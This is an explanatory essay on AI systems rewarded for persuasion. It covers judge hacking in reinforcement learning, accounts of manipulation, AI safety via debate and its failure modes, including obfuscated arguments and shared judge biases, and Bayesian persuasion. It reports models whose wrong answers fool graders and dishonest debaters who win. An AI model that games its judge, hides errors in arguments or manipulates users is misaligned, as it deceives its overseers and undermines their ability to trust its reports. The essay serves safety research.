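# AI systems rewarded for winning arguments rather than for being accurate and respecting autonomy

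## What a persuasion objective rewards and what it leaves out

An AI system has a persuasion objective when its success depends on winning someone over, such as getting a judge to side with it in a debate, a grader to accept its answer, or a voter to change an opinion. Developers rely on such verdicts mainly because tasks like summarising a long document or advising on a hard decision, unlike arithmetic, usually have no answer key, and a verdict from a person or another AI model is easier to get. But a wrong answer can also win a favourable verdict, and the verdict does not show whether the system was open about its evidence or whether the listener reached the conclusion by his or her own reasoning.

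A school mathematics problem shows the first gap. Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. How many did they draw altogether? The answer is 41. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models on problems like this one, with another language model grading the answers. One of the small models correctly calculated that Peter drew 8 pictures and Quincy 28, but then wrote that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. The grader, which had no access to the reference answer, scored the solution 0.82 out of 1 and accepted it.

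A second answer to the same problem might give a line of muddled working, then "41". Although correct, it may well fail, because Wang set the acceptance threshold so that one in five correct answers fell below it before training began.

### Policies, judges and proxies

The model being trained is the *policy*. The *judge* is the person or model whose verdict decides who wins or how much reward the policy gets. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) is training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it reward. In Wang's runs, the policy wrote eight answers to each problem and the judge scored them. The training algorithm then made the policy more likely to give answers that scored above the group's average and less likely to give those that scored below it. No step compares the answers with the correct one. If the other answers in a group average 0.6, a wrong answer that scores 0.82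 becomes more likely, just as a right answer with that score would.

The known correct answer, or *ground truth*, served only to check the results. The judge's verdict was a *proxy objective*, a measurable goal that training optimises in place of the goal people care about. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without achieving what its designers wanted it to measure. *Judge hacking* is reward hacking that exploits a judge's errors or biases. It is usually measured by the *false acceptance rate*, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts as right.

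A judge's verdicts can shape a model's behaviour without retraining. A developer can generate many answers and keep the one the judge likes best, or can instruct the model to win. A model can also learn a judge's preferences from earlier verdicts in its prompt. This is *in-context learning*, a change in behaviour that comes from the prompt or conversation without changing the model's weights. Set-ups also differ in whether the model has an opponent. In *debate*, two models argue against each other and a judge decides who wins. In *consultancy*, which serves as a comparison, a single model argues for an answer unopposed. The arithmetic is easiest to follow with one model, one judge and no opponent.

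### What the reward pays for

Suppose the judge gives 1 for an answer it accepts and 0 for one it rejects. (Wang's policies earned the graded score, but a yes-or-no version keeps the numbers simple.) Let *a* be the policy's accuracy, *t* the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *f* the false acceptance rate. The policy's average reward is then

R = a·t + (1 − a)·f

The first term is the reward from right answers and the second is the reward from wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent expression in terms of the grader's two error rates.

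| What changes | a | t | f | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 |
| The policy learns more mathematics | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 |
| The policy presents its right answers more convincingly | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.72 |
| The policy fools the judge | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| The policy fools the judge and gets worse at mathematics | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

Anyone looking only at the last column would pick the fourth row, and would prefer the fifth to the second. If the judge stayed as it was at the start, the policy would need an accuracy of about 0.93 to reach 0.86 by learning alone.

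Rewriting the formula as R = f + a·(t − f) shows that each extra point of accuracy adds t − f points to the reward. At the start, t − f is 0.6, so ten more points of accuracy add 0.06. Once the judge accepts 80% of wrong answers, t − f has shrunk to 0.1 and the same ten points add 0.01, and if f reaches t, they add nothing.

A higher false acceptance rate raises the reward by 1 − a per point. This gain is largest for a weak policy, which has the most wrong answers to pass off. At the starting point it is 0.4, compared with 0.6 for accuracy, so learning still raises the reward more. Once f passes 0.5, an increase in false acceptance raises the reward more than an equal increase in accuracy. The formula doesn't show how hard either increase is to achieve, which depends on the task and the judge. A policy can start hacking a judge even while accuracy earns more reward per point, if the judge's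 blind spots are easier to find than the mathematics is to learn.

Rad and colleagues' result seems more reassuring at first. In their model, the outcome of training depends on the sign of t − f, which statisticians call Youden's index. If it is positive, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero, and noise in the grader only slows the fall. If it is zero, the share drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. In their experiments on Python programming, with deliberately added noise, the outcome changed at zero, as predicted. Training with a judge that has t = 0.9 and f = 0.8 would therefore still reduce wrong answers, but slowly.

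The result holds for given error rates, which Rad and colleagues note can change during training. The rate f is also an average over every kind of wrong answer. Training strengthens the kinds of answer that score above the group average, so a mistake that the judge accepts 95% of the time can spread even while f looks harmless, and f rises as it spreads. In Wang's runs, the judges accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers before training and between 47% and 99% late in training, while accuracy on fresh problems stayed flat or fell.

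Lenient grading alone does not make wrong answers more common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined automatic test suites for code that passed too many faulty programs but still separated good from bad on average, and found no growth in the share of wrong solutions. However, close to half of the wrongly granted reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that could have been identified in advance. A test suite also has an advantage over a language model judge because it runs the program and is unaffected by how well the explanation reads.

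The third row of the table shows the benign side of persuasion, where the policy wins more often because it explains correct answers better. This can be hard to learn. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) that a model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, yet improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing a judge of the true verdict.

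### What even a perfect judge would miss

If the judge never errs, so that t = 1 and f = 0, the reward equals accuracy and the problem of the 31 pictures disappears. The formula still leaves out two other things that people want from an adviser.

*Transparency* is openness about who is speaking, with what aim, and on what evidence, including the evidence left out. *Autonomy* is a person's ability to form beliefs and make choices by their own reasoning, knowing who is influencing them. The two overlap, but a speaker can fail at one without failing at the other. Someone who publishes a mathematical proof anonymously withholds their identity but leaves readers free to decide whether to believe it. A relative who announces that he is about to make you feel guilty, and then does, is open about his aim but still uses guilt to influence you instead of appealing to your reasoning.

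Autonomy becomes relevant when the judge or listener is a person. That person's verdict shows what they concluded but not how they were persuaded, and the same verdict can be reached in very different ways.

### Persuasion and manipulation

In the broad sense, *persuasion* means changing someone's belief or choice through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Much of the philosophical work on it tries to distinguish the fair means from the unfair ones. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) begins with the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales team to work late. She can argue that customers shop later in summer, so late hours would bring more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion in a narrower, respectable sense, because the attempt is open and the staff can refuse. She can also threaten to fire them, which is coercion, because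 it leaves them only one acceptable option. A coerced employee still understands what is happening and can explain afterwards why she stayed.

Manipulation takes away that understanding. Susser and colleagues define it as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". On their account, only the hiddenness is essential, but manipulation typically also exploits a weakness in how people decide, such as giving too much weight to facts that come easily to mind. It works better the more closely it fits the individual.

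Their reason is their view of autonomy, which they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz. On this view, nobody decides free of outside influence, so an autonomous person is at most part author of his or her own life. That authorship is real because people treat their own reasons as the ones that count. They can weigh, discount or resist an influence only if they know of it. In a companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) rank this harm to autonomy as deeper than any economic loss that manipulation causes.

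*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by what a system's output contains. Rationally persuasive output gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the two are hard to separate in practice. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about his body. A chatbot conversation can mix the two in the same way, so a single label for the whole conversation is unreliable.

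Neither account requires a false statement. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) draws a narrower contrast between deceiving people and giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. This is a convenient rule of thumb, but it misses manipulation through true statements, as well as appeals to emotion that create no false belief.

The hiddenness condition has its own critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that people commonly call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulative, though all three are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues answer that a person who sees the pressure either cannot resist it, in which case it is coercion, or can resist it but gives in anyway, in which case bad reasons have persuaded her. This keeps the definition tidy but somewhat stretches the meaning of "coercion".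 The dispute matters for AI systems because a chatbot that openly plays on a user's guilt would not count as manipulative under a test for hidden influence, but would under the test that El-Sayed and colleagues propose. A broader working definition covers both hidden and open influence: *manipulation* is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning.

### True statements with a hidden aim, and open mistakes

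Susser and colleagues argue that accurate information can be used to manipulate you, even into a decision you would call better. In their example, you love martinis but worry about your weight, and you plan to spend the evening drinking. Your friends know this and, without telling you why, post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You read the articles and stay sober. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation because the friends influenced your decision without your knowledge. They say something similar, more cautiously, about Minnesota, which told its citizens that 90% of them paid their taxes. The figure was true, but the state may have hidden its aim of getting the other 10% to pay.

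No speaker can disclose every influence on a decision, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that this makes hiddenness too vague a criterion for manipulation. Susser and colleagues reply that people rely on assumptions about who is trying to influence them and why, and that these assumptions are reliable. A smoker who sees a graphic warning on a cigarette packet can work out roughly who put it there and why. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the warnings so that smokers would take up drinking, the same true warning would be manipulative.

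People who ask a chatbot a question ordinarily assume it is designed to answer it. If its developers have trained it to change people's minds instead, that assumption is wrong, even if every sentence the chatbot produces is true. In that case, even a perfectly accurate judge would not detect the problem, because the chatbot's statements contain no errors.

Influence can also respect a person's autonomy and still lead to harm or rely on poor reasons. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, good arguments persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal. The process respects the person's reasoning, but the meal is harmful because the child is allergic to one of the ingredients, which nobody involved could have known. In a second martini example from Susser and colleagues, different friends show the finest martinis to someone who ought not to drink. Their reasons are poor, but they tempt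 the person openly, and the person still makes their own choice.

The solution with 31 pictures is another example. It shows every step of the working, but it is wrong. A reader can find the mistake in a few seconds by adding 5, 8 and 28, yet the judge, who could have done the same, missed it.

### Whether manipulation requires intent

Susser and colleagues say that manipulation requires intent. People know and accept that some causes of their experience lie outside their awareness, but they do not expect somebody to meddle deliberately. The philosopher Robert Noggle's account also requires intent, and Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls it the most significant account of its type. In this account, a manipulator intends to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from what they should be.

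*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that defining manipulation by intention misses some cases in which the AI system itself is the source of the influence. The system's output may have no intention behind it, or only an opaque imitation of one, yet look like manipulation in every other respect.

Some philosophers and computer scientists respond by using a weaker definition of "intent". The philosopher Marcia Baron holds that a manipulator needs only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, treat intent as one of four dimensions of manipulation, along with incentives, covertness and harm. In their usage, a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that this implies nothing about minds or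 moral status. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a formal definition meant to cover RL systems and language agents, while acknowledging that talk of intent in artificial agents is contentious. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates that definition as a test, under which an agent caused an outcome intentionally if it would have chosen differently had the outcome been certain to happen anyway.

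The same question applies to an imaginary chatbot that earns reward whenever a user changes an opinion, and that has learned to tell a frightening but irrelevant story. If the change of opinion were guaranteed, the story would gain the chatbot nothing and any other reply would do as well, so the chatbot intended the change. Suppose instead that users were guaranteed not to notice how the story influences them. If the story works just as well on people who see through it, this guarantee makes no difference to which reply is best, and the chatbot did not intend to hide anything. It would then satisfy Baron's condition but fall outside the definition of Susser and colleagues, which requires the manipulator to intend the hiddenness, even though many users might never notice how the story had moved them.

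A single output is weak evidence here, since the small model that wrote 31 may have made an addition error. Carroll and colleagues want to distinguish influence that occurs by chance from a systematic pattern that helps bring about some further result. One approach they discuss is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence.

Other definitions don't require intent. *AI Deception* (2025) counts any behaviour that leads the receiver to false beliefs and benefits the system. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulative output doesn't mention intent either. Such definitions are much easier to apply to a trained model, because the text, the listener's beliefs and the reward can all be inspected, but they are too broad. Carroll and colleagues mention one that could cover a harmless story because it plays on its readers' emotions.

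Definitions of manipulation that don't require intent seem to fit a system with a persuasion objective better. Its developers may never have wanted it to manipulate anyone, and it may have nothing that could be called a plan, but the reward still reinforces manipulative tactics that win. Carroll and colleagues insist that even without such intent, designers are responsible for the safety of what they build. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several sources from which one could impute intent to an AI system: its designers, the product's purpose, the user, or the foreseeable effects.

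Incentives are easier to establish than intent. Carroll and colleagues define a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the system's reward in training. An incentive does not guarantee that the system will learn the behaviour, and systems can also learn manipulation in other ways, such as by imitating manipulative text on the internet. Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulation that AI systems learn in practice, and a developer can examine those incentives before training starts.

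## The debate game of 2018 and its conditions for rewarding truth

A developer who has no answer key can still train a second model to look for mistakes in the first model's answers. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) turned this idea into a game between two models, with a human judge. The game was meant for tasks too complicated for a person to do or to judge reliably alone. A judge who would never find the flaw in an answer may still recognise it when an opponent points it out, and so should accept wrong answers less often.

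### How the game works

The game has five steps.

1. Both models receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction such as to choose the one "who said the most useful true thing".
5. One model's win is the other's loss (the game is *zero-sum*), and training makes each model more likely to win.

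Both debaters can be copies of one network, which then learns by playing against itself, as the strongest Go programs did. Self-play keeps the two sides equally strong. Otherwise, the stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent could not refute. After training, the developer can ask a question and take the opening answer without running a debate.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with two debaters, Alice and Bob, who argue about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, she loses. She would also lose if she switched from Alaska to Hawaii, because that would concede that Bali beats her first answer. The debate follows a single line through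 an enormous tree of possible arguments, and if both players are strong, its result is evidence about the whole tree.

### Why winning should favour the truth

The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to make every statement fit the facts and all the other statements, while the opponent needs to find only one that doesn't fit. The rules strengthen this advantage, since a debater can win by exposing one flaw even if the other side made several good points. Competitive debating between people, by contrast, penalises speakers who leave any of their opponents' arguments unanswered. In the proposed game, both debaters also choose their own answers, so neither has to defend a bad case.

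Irving and colleagues hope that, if the claim is right, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at any *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. They treat the claim as something to test for each kind of question and judge. They also concede that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous. Rewarding both debaters whenever both seem honest, which might look safer, could let them collude on a consistent set of lies.

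### What a limited judge could settle

In the theoretical case for debate, the judge is like a computer program that must finish in *polynomial time*, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, this judge can settle only questions it can answer within that time. If one model proposes a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. If two models debate perfectly over enough turns, it can settle every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go, with a limit on the number of moves, is one such problem.

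Counting prime numbers shows how a short debate can cover so much work. There are 25 primes up to 100, of which 15 are below 50 and 10 above it. Suppose Alice claims there are 26. She must also give a figure for each half, and the two figures must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong. If she says 15 and 11, Bob challenges the 11. Alice splits that range in two, Bob again picks the half with the wrong figure, and after at most seven splits they are arguing about a single number, such as whether 99 is prime. The judge checks that number and some additions. For the primes up to a billion, about 30 splits are enough.

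The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, because Bob can challenge the right half only if he knows its correct count. It also assumes perfect play and a judge that applies the rules without error. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve all of PSPACE.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only four or six pixels of each image, while the debaters saw the whole image. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. They could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them.

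| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar free to change digit | Honest debater wins, liar commits to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column shows the game as Irving and colleagues intended it, with the liar committing to a digit. They played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a loss for the honest debater if the liar won any of them, which still gave the liar a generous chance. But once the liar had named a digit, the honest debater could pick pixels that ruled it out. Without this commitment, the liar won whenever the judge guessed wrong. With four pixels, most of the gain over random pixels came from making the liar commit.

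In many of the successful lies, the dishonest debater passed off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that these lies worked because of a rule that let debaters reveal only pixels with ink in them. Under that rule, the honest debater could never prove that a digit was not an 8 by showing a gap where an 8 would have a stroke.

The debaters in this experiment were not trained. Both chose their pixels with a search program that could consult the judge, so the results approximate what very good players could achieve but don't show whether training would produce such players. The experiment also didn't use language, which excluded most of the ways people mislead each other.

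### A judge who runs out of patience

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) analyse a mathematical model related to the pixel game. A world is a list of features, and each argument truthfully reveals one of them. The judge updates its belief by the rules of probability but stops listening after N arguments from each side. If the answer depends on N features or fewer, debate leads to the truth, because either debater can reveal every feature that matters. If it depends on N + 1 features, the judge's error can be as large as the answer scale allows.

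Suppose two debaters argue over whether eleven switches are all on. They are all on, but each debater can make only ten arguments. The honest debater shows that ten of the switches are on, and the opponent spends its turns on something irrelevant. A judge who expects each switch to be on half the time will be 50% confident in the right answer. A judge who expects a switch to be on only once in a hundred times will be 1% confident, even though every statement in the debate was true. If one switch were off, a single argument would be enough to prove it. Kovařík and Carey call such a question unfair because one side needs a much longer argument than the other.

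On other questions, partial evidence doesn't help the judge. If the question is whether an odd number of switches is on, the last hidden switch can always reverse the answer, so the judge either learns nothing until the end or changes its mind at every turn. A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing a fact that looks damaging until the opponent spends a turn explaining it. With enough such facts, the honest debater runs out of time.

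The judge in this model is close to ideal, except that it has limited patience and treats the evidence as if nobody had selected it. Kovařík and Carey leave biased judges to later work, but they suggest modelling one as a judge that starts from the wrong expectations, and they warn that failures found in worst cases might then become normal. In the example of the eleven switches, a judge who expects one switch in a hundred to be on may be right about switches in general and unlucky in this case. If that expectation is a prejudice, the judge will make the same mistake repeatedly.

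"AI safety via debate" also treats a large advantage for whoever speaks last as a warning sign. The digit experiment fits this pattern. With six pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 81.5% of the time when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. With commitment, it won more often and the order mattered less, with figures of 90.4% and 87.4%.

Irving and colleagues expected that above some level of judging ability, only the debaters' skill would limit the result, but they did not know whether people reach that level. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that, with AI judges, debate did better than consultancy when the judge's capability was above a threshold.

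### A false step that neither side can find

Even with a patient and unbiased judge, Bob can't expose a false claim unless he can find the error in it. He could expose the false count of primes because he knew the right figure for every range, but real models have limited computing power and may not be able to find the error. Beth Barnes described this problem in a 2020 post, *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*.

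Alice claims that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. Both debaters learn from a quick test that it isn't prime, but the test does not produce a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to find one. (The security of RSA encryption relies on this.) Alice argues that if the number had a factor, one would lie at or below its square root. She divides all the candidates into 100 ranges and states that each range contains no factor. Ninety-nine of her statements are true and one is false.

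Bob may challenge one statement. He can only guess, so 99 times out of 100 he picks a true one and loses. If he picks the false one, Alice splits that range into 100 smaller ranges and he must guess again, so his chance of finding the error both times is 1 in 10,000. Alice doesn't know where the error is either. Bob is right that the argument contains a mistake, but he cannot show the judge where, so Alice earns the reward for a false answer.

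A judge could run the quick test on this particular number. The same trick is more serious when no such shortcut exists and the judge has only Alice's argument to go on. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) write in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscated arguments emerged naturally in earlier experiments and are a likely outcome of debate in some settings.

*Doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2024, avoids the problem by requiring debaters to set out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge, instead of expanding only the part in dispute. An honest debater with limited computing power can then always win. But a model that writes a large piece of software would have to document how and why every part of it works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Much of the appeal of the 2018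 game was that it didn't require such a document.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the step-by-step narrowing, but Bob no longer has to find the error. In their protocol, Alice, the *prover*, breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses which subclaim to examine next, so she has to find a mistake in Bob's probabilities.

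Alice scores points by predicting the direction of Bob's errors. Suppose Bob has given a claim a probability of 90%. Alice says this is too high and breaks the claim into parts, and Bob's probabilities for the parts imply only 60% for the whole. Alice gains 0.3 and Bob loses 0.3. If she had said his figure was too low, she would have lost 0.3. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces Bob's probabilities. The stakes rise each round, so that an honest prover who finally exposes Bob's error recovers more than she lost earlier.

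In the example of the 100 ranges, Bob can now say that exactly one range contains a factor and that each has a 1% chance of being the one. This agrees with his opening estimate that the number is almost certainly not prime, so Alice cannot catch him in a contradiction. She can only choose a range, state that it contains no factor, and bet against the 99% probability he gives that statement. If the judge could check the range at once and Alice called 99% too low, she would gain 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and lose 0.99 in the other, for an average gain of zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that leave Alice almost nothing to gain, using an amount of computation comparable to hers.

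However, a dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a sound argument. If a correct proof has 100 necessary steps, Bob can say that exactly one is wrong and that each has a 1% chance of being the one. His estimate for each step is off by only one percentage point, yet he has denied the conclusion completely.

The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that are *stable*. An argument is stable with parameter ρ (rho) if a doubt of ε about each subclaim produces a doubt of at most ρ·ε about the conclusion. For the 100-step proof, ρ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast such precise arguments with the question of whether most studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies do, an opponent has to discredit a quarter of the favourable ones to remove the majority. A 1% doubt about each study then produces at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion, so ρ is 4.

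The difference matters because the average payoff the theorem guarantees to an honest prover is 1/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the depth of the debate. At a depth of three, this is 1/256 for a ρ of 4 and 1/100,000,000 for a ρ of 100, which is far too small to train on. A true answer that Alice can support only with unstable arguments will fail, as a false one would. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it errs on the side of safety, and suggest that machine-checked proofs could handle the mathematical parts of a debate.

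Besides stability, the theorem's guarantee that honesty is rewarded requires a prover that can correctly answer every subclaim in its own argument. The number of subclaims per round, *q*, also has to stay small, because the computation Bob must do contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. Alice would therefore have to spread her 100 ranges over several rounds. The guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still get an individual debate wrong. The definition of stability also had to be revised. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of the current authors found and corrected.

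### An attempt to train the protocol

A theorem about the best strategies doesn't establish whether training will find them. Irving and colleagues had already worried about a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with language models, but their models did not get far enough to show even this cycle.

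Guan and Hou used multiple-choice questions about long passages from the QuALITY reading benchmark. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. More capable language models replaced the human judge and decided by majority vote whether the final subclaims were true. In every iteration, Guan and Hou updated the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to these verdicts. Every fifth iteration, they trained the prover by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers.

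Neither model improved reliably. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative and its behaviour hardly changed, so Guan and Hou think a frozen prover would have done about as well. Larger models with three and eight billion parameters showed the same pattern, although 120 iterations with the eight-billion one took four days.

A transcript from the three-billion-parameter run suggests why. The prover's first subclaim did not represent the claim it was meant to support, and the next subclaim had little to do with the first. The estimator had the passage in its prompt but still answered close to 50% at every level. When the subclaims are this loosely connected, the judge's verdict on the last one is little evidence about the original answer, and the rewards that depend on that verdict become mostly noise. The estimator then has little to learn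 from, and the prover gets no consistent signal about how to exploit the estimator's mistakes.

Guan and Hou call this a mismatch between incentives and optimisation, and say that the failures are structural rather than a matter of scale. Their evidence for the second point is weak. They list small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among the limitations of their experiment, and any of these could explain the result. They also trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities, whereas its only objective in the theoretical game is to minimise the prover's winnings. They built no test with hidden flaws, so they didn't measure whether the protocol stops obfuscation. They mention agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses in their abstract, but the prover barely changed, so it cannot have learned to exploit much. They did find that incentives that were correct on paper gave these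 models too little to learn from. Training with simpler forms of debate has changed models' behaviour far more.

### Mistakes that judges share

The theorem for prover-estimator debate assumes that the judge answers the simplest questions correctly, and it defines the right answer to a hard question in terms of the judge's answers to simple ones. If people consistently get some simple question wrong, a debater who builds on their mistake counts as honest under this definition.

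Debaters can easily provoke such mistakes. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetorical tricks moved the verdicts of 369 people by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris and others argued in 2026, on theoretical grounds, that systematic errors of this kind could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the danger.

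The diversity of a jury matters more than its size. If seven judges each have a 60% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 71% of the time. If all seven share a bias and always vote together, the majority is right 60% of the time, no better than a single judge. On a question where a common prejudice leaves each judge with only a 40% chance, a majority of seven is right just 29% of the time, even if their votes are otherwise independent. Enlarging the jury makes that problem worse unless the new judges do not have the prejudice.

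Carro and colleagues tested juries of three to seven judges. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, but no voting or discussion scheme significantly helped groups of AI judges. When similar judges discussed a case, those in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs, but the pattern reversed in diverse panels. These results give the proposal some support, but a developer who replaces human judges with AI models to save money cannot count on the same benefit.

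The judge's reliability is also an open problem for attempts to base a *safety case* on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving outlined a debate-based one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). As Guan and Hou describe it, the sketch proposes fine-tuning a language model through a debate process that meets the requirements of the theory. If that process is prover-estimator debate, the debaters must know the answers to the subclaims they raise and be able to find stable arguments, and training must bring them close to equilibrium. Developers could partly monitor these conditions, because the prover's average payoff falls below a known threshold if training fails to produce correct answers. But they could not use the payoff to detect systematic errors in the verdicts, because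 the verdicts determine the payoff. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such errors among the remaining gaps, along with the possibility that debaters hide information in the subclaims they choose.

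## How a persuader can steer a judge without saying anything false

In Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, the debaters could not misreport a pixel, but the dishonest one sometimes won through its choice of pixels. Economists have studied the same possibility in courts, advertising and lobbying. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who truthfully reports every result to a judge who reasons perfectly and knows the prosecutor wants convictions. The prosecutor still gets twice as many convictions as there are guilty defendants.

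### The prosecutor's test

The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants a just verdict and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. (At exactly 50% she has no preference, and the model assumes she convicts.) Both initially put the probability of guilt at 30%. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses, and the law requires him to report the full results.

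If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation settles every case beyond doubt, she convicts 30 defendants in 100. His best choice is a test that flags every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it flags the 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant therefore has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty, and the judge convicts all 60. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

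Her verdicts are right in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. The test has only changed her mistakes from acquitting 30 guilty people to convicting 30 innocent ones.

The rules of probability don't protect the judge, because they require only that her beliefs after the test average out to the belief she started with. Here they do: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Within that limit, the prosecutor can distribute her beliefs as he likes. Making her more than 50% sure of guilt would gain him nothing, because she already convicts at 50%. Leaving her with some suspicion of the people she acquits would mean fewer convictions, because the average is fixed.

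The reward formula for persuasion gives the same result. The prosecutor argues for "guilty", which is correct 30% of the time (*a* = 0.3). The judge accepts it whenever it is correct (*t* = 1), and her false acceptance rate *f* is 3/7, or about 43%. His reward is therefore 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. The judge makes no error of reasoning, so a cleverer judge would have the same false acceptance rate.

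A stricter judge would do better, because the prosecutor would have to give her a more accurate test. The table shows the same calculation for other standards of proof.

| Investigation | Guilty convicted, per 100 defendants | Innocent convicted | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Complete | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's best, judge convicts at 50% | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Prosecutor's best, judge convicts at 75% | 30 | 10 | 90 |
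| Prosecutor's best, judge convicts at 90% | 30 | 3.3 | 96.7 |

The judge would have to commit to the higher standard in advance. Once the evidence has made her 60% sure of guilt, she prefers to convict, and a prosecutor who expects her to give in will supply the weaker test.

### Why the prosecutor needs to be believed

The result rests on a *commitment assumption*. The judge knows which test the prosecutor chose, and the prosecutor can't distort or conceal its outcome. His evidence persuades the judge because he is bound to be honest in this way. If he could secretly change the test, he would switch to one that flags everybody, and a judge who foresaw this would ignore the flag and acquit every defendant.

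Escudé (2023) analyses a persuader who gathers information in secret and has only a limited ability to misreport it. The listener is as sceptical as possible and, in equilibrium, learns everything the persuader has discovered. The persuader gains when her claims are easier to verify, because verification works like extra commitment.

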